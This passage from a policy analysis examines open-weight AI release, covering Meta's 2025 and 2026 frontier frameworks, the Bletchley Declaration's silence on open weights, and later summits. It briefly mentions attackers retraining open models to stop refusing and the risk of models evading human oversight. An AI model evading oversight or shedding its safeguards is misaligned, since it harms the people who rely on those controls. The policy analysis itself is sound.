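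The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge had 15 researchers score each company from 0 to 2 on all 42 practices. This is a fair way to compare companies that run their own models. But several of the practices depend on an API, so a company that only published weights could not have earned full marks, however careful it was.

### From Seoul to Meta's first framework

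In 2023 DSIT had only described options for companies. In May 2024, at the summit in Seoul that followed Bletchley, companies committed to setting risk thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen of them agreed to publish safety protocols under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy. One was Meta, which had published model weights and had agreed to state in advance what risk it would find intolerable.

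Meta (2025) did so in its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It set three levels:

| Level | What the model would do | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, with no way to mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| High | Give significant help towards such a scenario without enabling it | Do not release |
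| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release |

This was more definite than anything in Meta's 2023 reply or in DSIT's paragraph on open-sourcing. A high-risk model would stay inside the company until Meta had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta also wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, subject to the framework. The accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), linked the framework to Meta's Seoul commitment and argued that open source encourages competition by giving people free access to expensive technology.

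Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a marginal-risk test, so its result depends on the choice of baseline. If a rival's closed model could already help with the same attack, Meta's model would not be unique and might fall below the critical level. But the rival can monitor its customers and ban them, and nobody could do that with Meta's model after an open release. The test works properly only if the baseline accounts for how people can access the existing model, and Meta's definition doesn't mention access.

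The framework was also inconsistent about which models it covered. Its introduction included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the definition at the back included only models that exceed them. The narrower wording would exclude an open model that only matched the best closed one, as Llama 3.1-405B had in 2024.

Meta's examples of safety measures were fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, screening users, blocking some locations, and staged release to give the outside world time to prepare. These suit closed services better than open models. Staged release is the most useful for an open model, if people use the time to prepare.

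In its commentary *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the framework as a concession from a company that had campaigned hard for open source. The Center noted that Meta had already promised thresholds at Seoul, and criticised the framework for considering misuse by people but not what AI agents might do themselves.

### Meta's 2026 framework

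Meta replaced this policy on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which treats closed and open release as separate kinds of deployment. The framework also fills several of the gaps in DSIT's paragraph. Meta named its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the decision-makers. It also promised to publish a report on each frontier model it releases, and to update the report if a closed model later becomes open. Both decision-makers work for Meta, so the framework provides internal accountability but not independent control.

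Meta's testing rules follow the same logic as the worked example. Meta assumes that an attacker can send requests and try jailbreaks if the deployment is closed, and can train the model further if the release is open or an API allows fine-tuning. Before publishing weights, Meta says it will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. DSIT had wanted outside evaluators to be able to do such training.

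The cyber test shows how the thresholds work in practice. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops there. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model that solves a typical challenge only one time in eight can therefore trigger the harder tests. Meta provisionally rates such a model high and holds back that deployment until it has finished them. A model might pass this test as a closed service and fail it after fine-tuning, in which case Meta could offer the service and withhold the weights.

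In other ways the 2026 version is looser. At the high level, Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", though the old framework also let it release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate. At the critical level, Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations". But it lowered the threshold for both ratings from uniquely enabling a catastrophic scenario to substantially contributing to one, so more models should reach them.

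Whether Meta can release a model openly depends on what it accepts as a sufficient mitigation. If a mitigation has to survive an attacker who can retrain the model, as Meta's own testing rules imply, then few known safeguards qualify, and "Deploy with mitigations" may still mean keeping the weights private. But one of the framework's examples tests only whether the model refuses or answers safely when asked about biological weapons. It must do so at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under attack, though Meta says it may demand more in riskier deployments. Even a perfect score would show little about the safety of an open model, because an attacker could retrain it to stop refusing.

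Meta's new definition of frontier AI is an improvement. Once Meta has found that a model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards, the definition covers every model at least as advanced. These models stay within the policy even after competitors overtake them, whereas they would drop out under the summit's definition. The policy also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

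### Closed and open models side by side

Meta's public position on open release had been changing for some time. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". By July 2025 he was saying that the company had to be careful about what it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025). In its 2025 framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. In the corresponding passage of the 2026 version, Meta dropped that statement but still praised the transparency that comes from sharing weights.

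Meta's releases changed in the same way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta planned to open-source versions of its next models while keeping some of the largest proprietary. It released Muse Spark that month as a closed model. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for removing obstacles that made it harder for American open models to compete.

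Meta's strategy looks like the practice DSIT had hinted at, with open release for some models and controlled access for the most capable. Meta also had a commercial reason for it, so it isn't good evidence that the safety argument persuaded the company. Axios read the strategy as a hedge, in which open models attract developers and closed ones protect Meta's advantage where size matters most. Alibaba, a Chinese company that had also championed openness, had recently kept its most powerful Qwen models proprietary.

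## What the Declaration and the summit discussions said about open release

The UK could decide the content of its guidance to companies on its own, but the Bletchley Declaration needed the agreement of 28 countries and the European Union. The Declaration does not mention open release, although participants raised the subject in at least three of the eight roundtables held the same day. Only the Declaration shows what governments accepted. The roundtables were closed, and the official summaries and a few attendees' recollections of them do not commit any government.

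### A search of the text

The Declaration on the UK government's website does not contain the terms "open source", "open weights", "weights" or "release". "Open" occurs once, where the signatories promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions. "Access" occurs only as part of "accessibility", in a list of areas where AI is already in use. The government updated the page in February 2025 but did not change the wording it had issued on 1 November 2023.

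The Bletchley Declaration does not mention APIs or ask anyone to keep model weights private. It does say that AI should be "designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely. That covers publishing weights, which is a way of deploying a model, but it also covers nearly everything else a developer does.

Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's summit representative, told MPs a week after the summit that the Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Its clauses therefore matter mainly because people could later cite them in arguments for or against open release.

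### What the clauses would mean for published weights

The Declaration defines frontier AI more broadly than the government's papers do. Its definition covers general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The papers' definition left out the biological design tools that worried DSIT, which developers often open-source. Under the Declaration, a university group that publishes the weights of such a tool might be developing frontier AI, even if it has never trained a language model.

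The drafting leaves some doubt about this because the signatories did not explain "relevant", and the requirement to match or exceed "today's most advanced models" may apply to narrow tools as well as general ones. For general-purpose models they kept the relative standard, so an open model can drop out of the definition as newer models surpass it, without becoming any safer. Supporters of open release could accept the definition because most open models fall short of the frontier, and opponents could accept it because it covers any model that reaches the frontier, however people obtain it.

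The Declaration is firmest on **the responsibility of developers**. It states that those developing frontier capabilities have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, above all those that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". They should meet it through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The same sentence calls for attention to safety "across the AI lifecycle", which is difficult for a developer that publishes weights, because other people control the copies for most of the model's life.

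An opponent of open release could argue that nobody can be responsible for a system throughout its life after giving up the means to correct or withdraw it. A supporter could reply that a developer meets its responsibility by testing the model properly before release, and that publishing the weights lets more people look for faults afterwards. The Declaration's wording is compatible with both arguments. It may also cover someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it into something more dangerous, since that person is arguably developing frontier capabilities. The signatories did not say how that person and the original developer would share responsibility.

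Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, told the same committee that much of the advocacy for open source was about making models transparent. The Declaration encourages "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about developers' plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but it does not ask developers to reveal the models themselves. A company that published a detailed plan and kept its weights private would satisfy this clause better than one that published its weights without a plan.

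A developer that published both would still find monitoring difficult. It could follow incident reports and outside research, and the wording is loose enough that this might satisfy it. Supporters of openness could welcome the general call for transparency, while opponents could read "context-appropriate" as permission to withhold anything that might help an attacker, including weights.

The Bletchley Declaration says that countries "should consider the importance of" proportionate and pro-innovation governance that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". This is a very mild request. Read literally, it leans slightly towards openness, since governments would maximise the benefits but only take account of the risks. A supporter of open release could cite it against a licensing scheme for every downloadable model.

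Yet proportionality depends on the size of the danger, and the signatories had accepted in the previous paragraph that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". An opponent of open release could reasonably argue that it would be proportionate to ban publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons. Nothing changes for the developer until its own government chooses between these arguments.

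The Declaration allows governments to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and its agenda for future work repeats that approaches may differ. Under the Declaration, one country could impose stricter rules on models with public weights while another exempted them from rules that apply to closed models.

This freedom benefits governments that favour open release more than those that want to restrict it. If one country bans publication of a model's weights and another allows it, people in the first country can download the weights once a developer in the second publishes them. The ban then protects the first country only to the extent that it can stop those downloads. The signatories wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", but they left the risk from open release to national decisions, which cannot contain it.

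Supporters of open release can also quote the Declaration's passage on bridging the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity. A free model that runs on local computers is an obvious way to do that, especially where companies cannot afford to train their own. But cheap API access, training courses and shared computing would also help, so opponents of open release had no reason to object to the passage.

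### What the chairs reported

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the programme published on 16 October, lists open source on the agenda of two roundtables. Journalists were kept out of the sessions, but Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that the chairs described the discussions in a livestream at the end of the first day.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the main points of each 1 November roundtable, which officials had discussed with that roundtable's chair. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), dated 2 November, covers the whole summit. The UK issued both as chair of the summit and stated that the roundtable summaries were not UK policy. The summaries are not minutes, and they do not attribute points to individual speakers and rarely indicate how many people agreed.

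The table lists every reference to open models in the two documents.

| Where | Chair | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtable 2, on unpredictable advances: agenda | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | "implications for future AI development, including open-source" |
| Roundtable 2: conclusions | Yi Zeng | Open access models have "some benefits like transparency and enabling research", but nobody can withdraw a dangerous open access model after its release. The potential of open access models for misuse "merits particular concern", though people need to discuss the risks and benefits openly |
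| Roundtable 6, on national policy: agenda | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | "approaches to open-source AI models" |
| Roundtable 7, on the international community: conclusions | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | More countries will host frontier systems, "including open-source models which can quickly spread" |
| Roundtable 8, on the scientific community: conclusions | Angela McLean, UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Scientists should discuss open and closed release, "but not too heatedly", and take the size of models into account |
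| Chair's Summary, 2 November | UK government | "There was a debate about open-source models", which "might pose particular risks for safety but might also promote innovation and transparency", including in safety techniques |

The roundtable summaries refer to open models seven times, and the Chair's Summary does so once. Three of the seven references are to "open access" models, all in a single passage. Ministers met again on 2 November to discuss priorities up to 2028 and future cooperation. The summaries of those sessions, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not mention open models.

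Zeng's roundtable produced the fullest statement on open release. It repeats the point from DSIT's discussion paper that release is permanent, but applies it only to models with dangerous capabilities, so it does not rule out publishing others. Finlay's roundtable on national policy was the natural place for a recommendation, and open-source models were on its agenda, but its conclusions do not mention them. Participants may have run out of time or failed to agree, or officials may have left the subject out when they condensed the discussion.

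The sentence from Cuéllar's roundtable includes open-source models among the frontier systems that more countries would soon host. The experts GO-Science consulted had mostly expected open models to stay behind the frontier. The roundtable's participants either disagreed or used "frontier" more loosely.

Only McLean's group proposed a way of distinguishing between models, which was by size. At any one time size is a plausible guide, since larger models are usually more capable and cost more to run. It does not stay reliable for long, because newer small models soon catch up with older large ones. The group also wanted "non-removable off switches", which would be very hard to guarantee in a model that anyone can alter, and warned about concentrated power, a concern that is one of the main arguments for open release. The summary does not connect either point to the remark about open and closed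 models.

Two other sessions discussed the spread of AI without mentioning open models. The roundtable on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, expected frontier systems to become "more prevalent and accessible to bad actors". The roundtable on responsible scaling, chaired by Michelle Donelan, concluded that society might need to become more resilient to "a world in which proliferation of capable AI systems is the norm". That conclusion applies whether or not governments restrict open release.

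The Chair's Summary lists eight topics under the heading of "more ambitious policies" to take up at later summits. The sixth is the debate about open-source models, but the entry contains no policy. The UK recorded agreement elsewhere in the list, for example on the need for common international safety standards, so its use of the word "debate" here suggests that there was no agreement on open models to record. The summary mentions market concentration separately, near the end, and does not link it to open models.

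### Zeng and Wu in public

ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that Yi Zeng (called "Yi" in the article), who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, summarised his group's concerns that open-sourcing AI could be a major risk. Zeng recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from the open-source operating systems Linux and BSD. He said that with large AI models, people had to consider "whether the paradigm for open source can continue", and asked how anyone could prevent misuse.

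ITPro's phrase "major risk" makes the group sound more decided than Zeng's own words do. The official summary also includes the benefits of open release and the need for further discussion. The two accounts show that the group was worried, but neither records an agreement that developers should keep weights private.

ITPro contrasted Zeng with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, who called on countries to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". Wu presented this as part of giving developing countries a larger voice in AI governance. He was speaking for his government, while Zeng was reporting what a mixed group of participants had said, so their differing statements do not show a split in China's position. China agreed to the Declaration even though it did not include Wu's call.

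### What participants recalled

Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Clifford which points in the Declaration or the roundtables had been hardest to agree on. Clifford would not describe the negotiations or what individuals had said, but he named three themes on which big questions remained. The first was open source, which he expected to be "one of the thorniest issues for policymakers internationally". The others were how broadly to define safety and what to do about the small number of companies able to build the most powerful models.

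Clifford gave both sides of what he called an increasingly polarised debate. Supporters wanted to learn how powerful systems were built, to be able to adapt them, and to avoid leaving them to a few American companies. Opponents saw publishing a dangerous model as "irreversible proliferation". Clifford defined open source as releasing the full model, including the code used in training. That is a stricter standard than open release, but the objection that publication can't be reversed applies to both.

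Clifford also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that open source "came up in the communiqué and the roundtables". The Declaration, which he called the communiqué, does not contain the term "open source", so he probably meant that governments had discussed it while negotiating the text. As the host's representative, he was well placed to know, but this single brief remark does not establish that any government proposed a clause on open release or that another blocked one.

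Jess Whittlestone, a delegate from the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought the summit had covered too many topics to discuss open release in depth. She said in TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) that her discussions produced "quite a bit of agreement" that the debate should move beyond a choice between open and closed. Participants still differed over what should replace that choice and what to prioritise.

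In its reflections on the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described a contentious debate over whether concerns about security or misuse could justify limiting open-sourcing in some cases. It also saw "some convergence" on no longer treating release as either open or closed, and urged governments, especially the UK's, to consult widely and set out intermediate options. Whittlestone worked at the Centre, so its account adds detail to hers but does not independently confirm it. The official summaries do not mention the convergence, but it is plausible because people who disagree about where to draw a line can easily agree that there should be more than two categories.

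### The story that "open source" was spoken twice

OpenUK, a body that represents open technology in the UK, gives a very different account in its *AI Openness Report* (2025). Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, compared Bletchley with the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where she said speakers had used the term "open source" constantly. At Bletchley, "the story goes", people said it twice, once on behalf of China and once on behalf of France. Brock named no source, and her wording presents the story as hearsay.

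The claim that people said "open source" only twice is almost certainly wrong for the summit as a whole. Zeng, Cuéllar and McLean all reported discussion of open models from their roundtables, the UK recorded a debate, and Clifford and Whittlestone both remembered the subject coming up. The summaries are not transcripts, and some use other terms, so they can't provide an exact count, but it is very unlikely that people debated open-source models and used the phrase only twice.

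The story might be a distorted account of the governments' public statements. Wu's speech would explain the Chinese mention, but the official summaries do not identify a French one. OpenUK's broader complaint that Bletchley gave open source much less attention than Paris did is more plausible. Whittlestone also thought the summit had left too little room for open source.

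## Why the Declaration left open weights unresolved

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the UK's summary of the summit gives a reason for leaving out open release. The most likely explanation is that governments disagreed about open release and wanted a general statement they could all sign. One of the UK's representatives later confirmed that open release was contested and that the text had to stay general, but he did not say that the disagreement had kept the subject out, so this explanation is partly an inference.

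### The nearest thing to an official explanation

Matt Clifford gave the fullest account a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He told MPs that the UK and the US had well-documented differences with China, and that it had felt important to find some common ground. "We obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level," he said. When the chair later asked where agreement had been hardest, he named open source first.

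Clifford's two answers together suggest a plausible explanation, but he was replying to separate questions and did not connect them himself. He also declined to discuss the negotiations, so he may have known of a direct link that he could not mention.

Clifford's account of safety makes it unlikely that officials overlooked open release, which limits access less than any other way of releasing a model. Asked what the government meant by safety, he began with what powerful systems can do, "who has access to them", and how to limit that access appropriately.

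Viscount Camrose, then Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, gave evidence on 28 November 2023 for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). According to the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), he acknowledged "innovation arguments both ways". He said that if open models could be frozen in their current state, "we would be very much in favour ...", but he worried that the next generation might empower malicious actors.

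Camrose was describing UK policy, not the Declaration, but his answer suggests that the UK government had no firm position on open models four weeks after hosting the summit. A government that could see both sides had little reason to use its limited negotiating time on a clause about them.

### What governments wanted in 2023

**China** was the most explicit, because Wu Zhaohui had called for open-source AI at the summit itself.

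France had a commercial interest in openness. Mistral, a Paris company, had released the weights of its first model in September 2023. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the UK invited Mistral because its focus on open source made it "an important voice to have at the table". IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit*, a commentary from a French research institute, described open source as Europe's most direct way into the AI market, since building giant new models from scratch was harder. This was the institute's opinion, not the French government's.

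The **United Arab Emirates** probably would not have welcomed a text against open models, though this is a guess based on its funding of them. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released the weights of Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its day.

The United States had just postponed its own decision on open weights. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 stated that publishing the weights of powerful models could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society and report to the President with recommendations. Some academics were still suspicious of the order. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Mark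 Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that the order "could have huge repercussions" for open-source AI and open science.

The European Union went to Bletchley without a settled position on regulating foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. It was in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed duties for developers of these models, including open-source ones. In November, shortly after the summit, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Some member states also signed the Declaration in their own right.

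OpenUK has given different accounts of who raised the subject. Its report on the 2026 summit first names the French and US delegations, then on the next page the Chinese and French. Every version includes France, which fits France's commercial interest, but the accounts are too inconsistent to establish what any delegation said.

### Companies and campaigners

Meta and Mistral were the best-known firms at Bletchley that published the weights of their language models. The UK government included both in the leaders' session on testing, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Safety Testing* (2023).

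The firms with closed models did not ask for a general ban on open release, at least in public. Microsoft and Google told the House of Lords committee that they were very supportive of open technologies, but thought that powerful open language models needed more guardrails because they created significant security risks. Stability AI, which published its models' weights, wanted the government to make open innovation and competition an explicit aim of policy. The committee called the arguments nuanced and "shaped in part by stakeholders' particular interests".

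The day before the summit, the non-profit Mozilla Foundation published an open letter arguing that AI needed both openness and safety. Scientific American reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it. Seger and colleagues had argued for more caution about openness a month earlier. Several Chinese academics at Bletchley went further than the Declaration on safety in general. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that they had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against existential risk.

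Among the governments whose positions are known, some wanted to promote openness and others were undecided. None is on record as asking for a ban. The US order recognised both benefits and risks, as did Camrose, and the EU was divided internally. These positions would have made a restrictive clause very hard to agree, and one endorsing openness only slightly easier.

### Disagreement and the need for consensus

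Disagreement may explain why the Declaration does not mention open weights, since the roundtables, Clifford's evidence and the Chair's Summary all contain signs of argument over the issue. The contrast between the Declaration and the summary is suggestive, because the UK could mention the debate in its own text but needed everybody's agreement for the Declaration.

That contrast may simply reflect timing. Governments agreed the Declaration on the first day, and the UK published its summary on the second, after the roundtables. Officials may have included open models only because participants had talked about them. But the subject was already on the published agenda in mid-October, so the discussion was no surprise.

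A better objection is that the negotiators settled other disputes. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that what counted as frontier AI had been contentious before the process began, yet the signatories agreed on a definition. They also disagreed about whether safety should include bias and discrimination, and dealt with that by mentioning both everyday and catastrophic harms. They could have treated open release the same way, with a sentence recognising its benefits and risks.

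Disagreement is therefore a good explanation for why the Declaration sets no rule on open weights, but only a fair one for why it doesn't mention them at all. Negotiators may have tried to write a balanced sentence and failed to agree on the balance, or they may have decided that any sentence everyone could accept would be too bland to include.

### Decisions pending in Washington and Brussels

The American order may explain the caution. The President had used it to ask for advice on open weights, and US officials would not have wanted to sign an international position on the subject two days later. If so, the US would have avoided the question until the resulting report arrived in the summer of 2024, and then become more willing to discuss it.

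In July 2024, the US Commerce Department reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that point, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The texts from the Seoul summit two months earlier had also avoided the subject, which is consistent with the US not yet having settled its policy.

But nobody involved in the negotiations has publicly given the American study as a reason. The pending study explains why the US would refuse to take a side, but not why it would refuse to mention the question. The order also contained balanced language that the Declaration could have borrowed without prejudging anything.

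The argument from the EU's negotiations is similar, but the dates fit less well. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. The EU therefore had a detailed position on open models by the time of the summit, but the leaders' texts from Seoul still did not mention them.

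The Declaration's clause on national circumstances also let both governments set their own policies, so neither had to keep open models out of the text to preserve its domestic options. Unfinished decisions probably made negotiators more cautious, but they were unlikely to have been the main reason the Declaration left open weights unresolved.

### An agenda about the frontier

The UK focused the Bletchley summit on the most advanced models, and its papers forecast that open models would stay behind those. Officials might have concluded that they could deal with open release later. Camrose's evidence supports this explanation, because he was content with the open models of 2023 but worried about their successors. The House of Lords committee also thought that open models were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years.

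This explanation is weak because the whole summit was about what might happen later. Clifford justified its timing by pointing to models that companies were expected to release in 2024, and he thought the risk from current models was relatively low. Danger from the next generation of open models was the same kind of problem as danger from the next closed models, so it should have qualified for the Declaration on the same grounds. The UK had already judged it relevant enough for two roundtables.

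A more convincing version of the explanation is that, at a summit about catastrophic risk, open release comes up mainly as a danger, and people who value it for competition or development have less reason to raise it. Scientific American reported that 11 organisations at Bletchley had signed an open letter criticising the focus on future risks at the expense of discrimination, economic displacement and other present harms. A broader agenda would have made it easier to include a sentence about the benefits of open models. If this is right, open release should appear in later declarations when hosts choose other themes.

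### A statement that settled no release practice

The Declaration's silence on open weights seems less remarkable given what else the signatories left undecided. They did not say when a developer should offer a model through an API, how much testing was enough or who should check the results, and they set no risk threshold. Looking only at open release can make the omission seem more deliberate than it was.

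This explanation has the best documentary support, because anyone can confirm it from the text and Clifford said that officials had kept the Declaration general. Meyer found few firm commitments in it at the time, which he thought natural for the first declaration of its kind and a compromise between rivals. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the Declaration would have no real impact on regulation, and that the American order, the EU's Act and the G7's code of conduct all had more substance.

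Time was also short, because Sunak had decided on the summit only that summer and Clifford thought it important to hold it before the next models appeared. Clifford also said that officials, if asked that summer, would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. A government with that aim would prefer a short, general text to a longer argument about release.

The Declaration sets no rule on open weights because it is a general statement of principles, but there is probably another reason it doesn't mention them at all. A statement of principles can mention a disputed practice without regulating it, and the signatories were specific enough to name biotechnology, cybersecurity and disinformation and to ask developers for safety testing.

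### Lobbying from both sides

Companies tried to influence the debate around the summit. Meyer referred to a "flurry of lobbying" beforehand and was not surprised that the Declaration mostly recorded what governments already believed. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) said US technology companies were partly responsible for the shift in AI governance towards catastrophic risk, but that rules were unlikely to work without their support. Scientific American pointed out that the term "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had set up.

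Critics called this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own interest. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the House of Lords committee against a "government-protected cartel" that used speculative claims about risk to escape competition. *Countries and tech giants collaborate on global AI safety regulation*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised the concern that exaggerated claims about risk would lead to limits on open-source development. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule amounted to capture, and noted that even challengers to the large companies were asking governments to intervene.

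None of this shows how lobbying affected the Declaration's treatment of open release. The text might have included a warning about open models if the closed laboratories had prevailed, or praise for them if Meta and Mistral had. Its silence could mean that the two sides cancelled out, or that lobbyists never discussed this part of the text with negotiators. Because lobbying could explain almost any outcome, the silence is weak evidence that it had an effect.

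The stronger claim is that companies may have influenced which risks the summit covered and whose language it used, which could have made it harder to discuss the benefits of open release. But there is no public evidence that any company asked a government to add or remove a sentence about open release.

### The test of Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Later summits offer a check on some of these explanations, because many of the same governments negotiated new texts there. If the need for consensus kept open release out of the Bletchley Declaration, later texts with similar signatories should have omitted it too.

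| Text | Who agreed to it | What it contains on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; all 10 had been at Bletchley | Nothing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including 25 of the Bletchley 28 but not China | No mention of open source or weights; covers "commercially or publicly available" frontier models |
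| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including France and China but not the UK or US | A focus on open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including 26 of the Bletchley 28 | Open-source AI applications, "where appropriate", can help AI systems to spread |

The leaders at Seoul were a much smaller and more like-minded group than those at Bletchley, and China was not among them. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) affirms openness in scientific cooperation but does not mention open models. China's enthusiasm for open source therefore cannot have been the only obstacle. Either the remaining governments still disagreed, or none of them thought the subject worth raising.

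The ministers' statement is much more detailed, so it is a better test of whether the Bletchley Declaration omitted open weights merely because its text was so general. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, and planned to identify thresholds at which those risks would become severe. They mentioned models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight.

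The ministers also listed factors that governments might consider when they assess a model, including its safeguards, their robustness against attack, its "deployment contexts" and its "reach". The assessment of each factor would change if anyone could download the model's weights, yet the ministers did not mention weights. Their phrase "publicly available" covers both open models and chatbots that anybody can use on a website. Governments still avoided the subject of open release when they became more specific about risk, so generality alone does not explain the omission.

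The Seoul summit fits the other explanations about equally well, because the American study was unfinished, the UK was co-host, and the summit kept Bletchley's focus on frontier risk. In other settings, the UK was becoming more supportive of openness. Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*, published around the time of the summit, reported that Sunak had backed open source ten days earlier.

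The hosts of the Paris summit chose a broader theme, and the summit's text promoted open models. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated to member states four days before adoption, includes "open AI models" among its main principles and calls for action to avoid market concentration. Its reference to each country's framework gives governments the same freedom they had at Bletchley, so the French and Indian co-chairs were able to mention openness without binding anyone.

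Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the UK and the US did not sign the Paris statement. The UK said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security; its stated objections did not concern open models. Because the two countries did not sign, the statement is not evidence of what all the Bletchley governments would have accepted.

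The New Delhi text suggests that the need for consensus did not rule out any mention of open source. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text with a list of endorsements, which includes every country from Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye. The US, China, France, the UK and the UAE all agreed to a sentence stating that open-source AI applications can make AI easier to copy and adapt.

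The sentence is very limited, though. It refers to "applications", which might mean software built on a model rather than the model itself. The signatories placed it under economic growth, and the paragraph on secure and trusted AI does not discuss open release. They accepted openness as a benefit but avoided the harder question of whether a developer should publish a model that could cause serious harm. None of the four summits resolved that question.

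Disagreement can therefore explain why there was no agreed limit on open release, but not why the words "open source" were missing. The summits' agendas explain the wording better, since the term appears in the texts from the two summits about access and public benefit but not in those from the two about frontier risk. However, four summits are very few to generalise from, and they differed in several other ways. France and India were keener on open models than the UK had been, so the hosts' preferences may have mattered as much as the theme.

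### How company positions had moved by July 2026

If company lobbying had determined the Declaration, companies would have lobbied quite differently by 2026. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. He read it as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds.

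The signatories argued that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since people can breach or misuse it and outsiders may not notice its failures. Like GO-Science in 2023, they also objected to relying on a few closed models. They defended distillation (training one model on another's answers), which DSIT had treated as a way for capabilities to spread beyond a developer's control.

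Google and OpenAI joined in supporting open-weight AI over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. In 2023, Google and Microsoft had asked for more guardrails on powerful open models. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a company can support open weights in general and still want limits on the most dangerous models, but the emphasis had changed a great deal.

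OpenAI's position had moved back and forth. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenUK recalled, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In February 2026 he warned in New Delhi that capable open biological models could help people create new pathogens. Five months later OpenAI signed the letter.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeated DSIT's point that nobody can recall weights after release. In a reply published three days after the letter, Anthropic warned about cyber and biological attacks and called for action against industrial-scale distillation. Willison quotes the company as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". So even the best-known sceptic among the large developers was not asking for a ban, the simplest rule that governments could have adopted.

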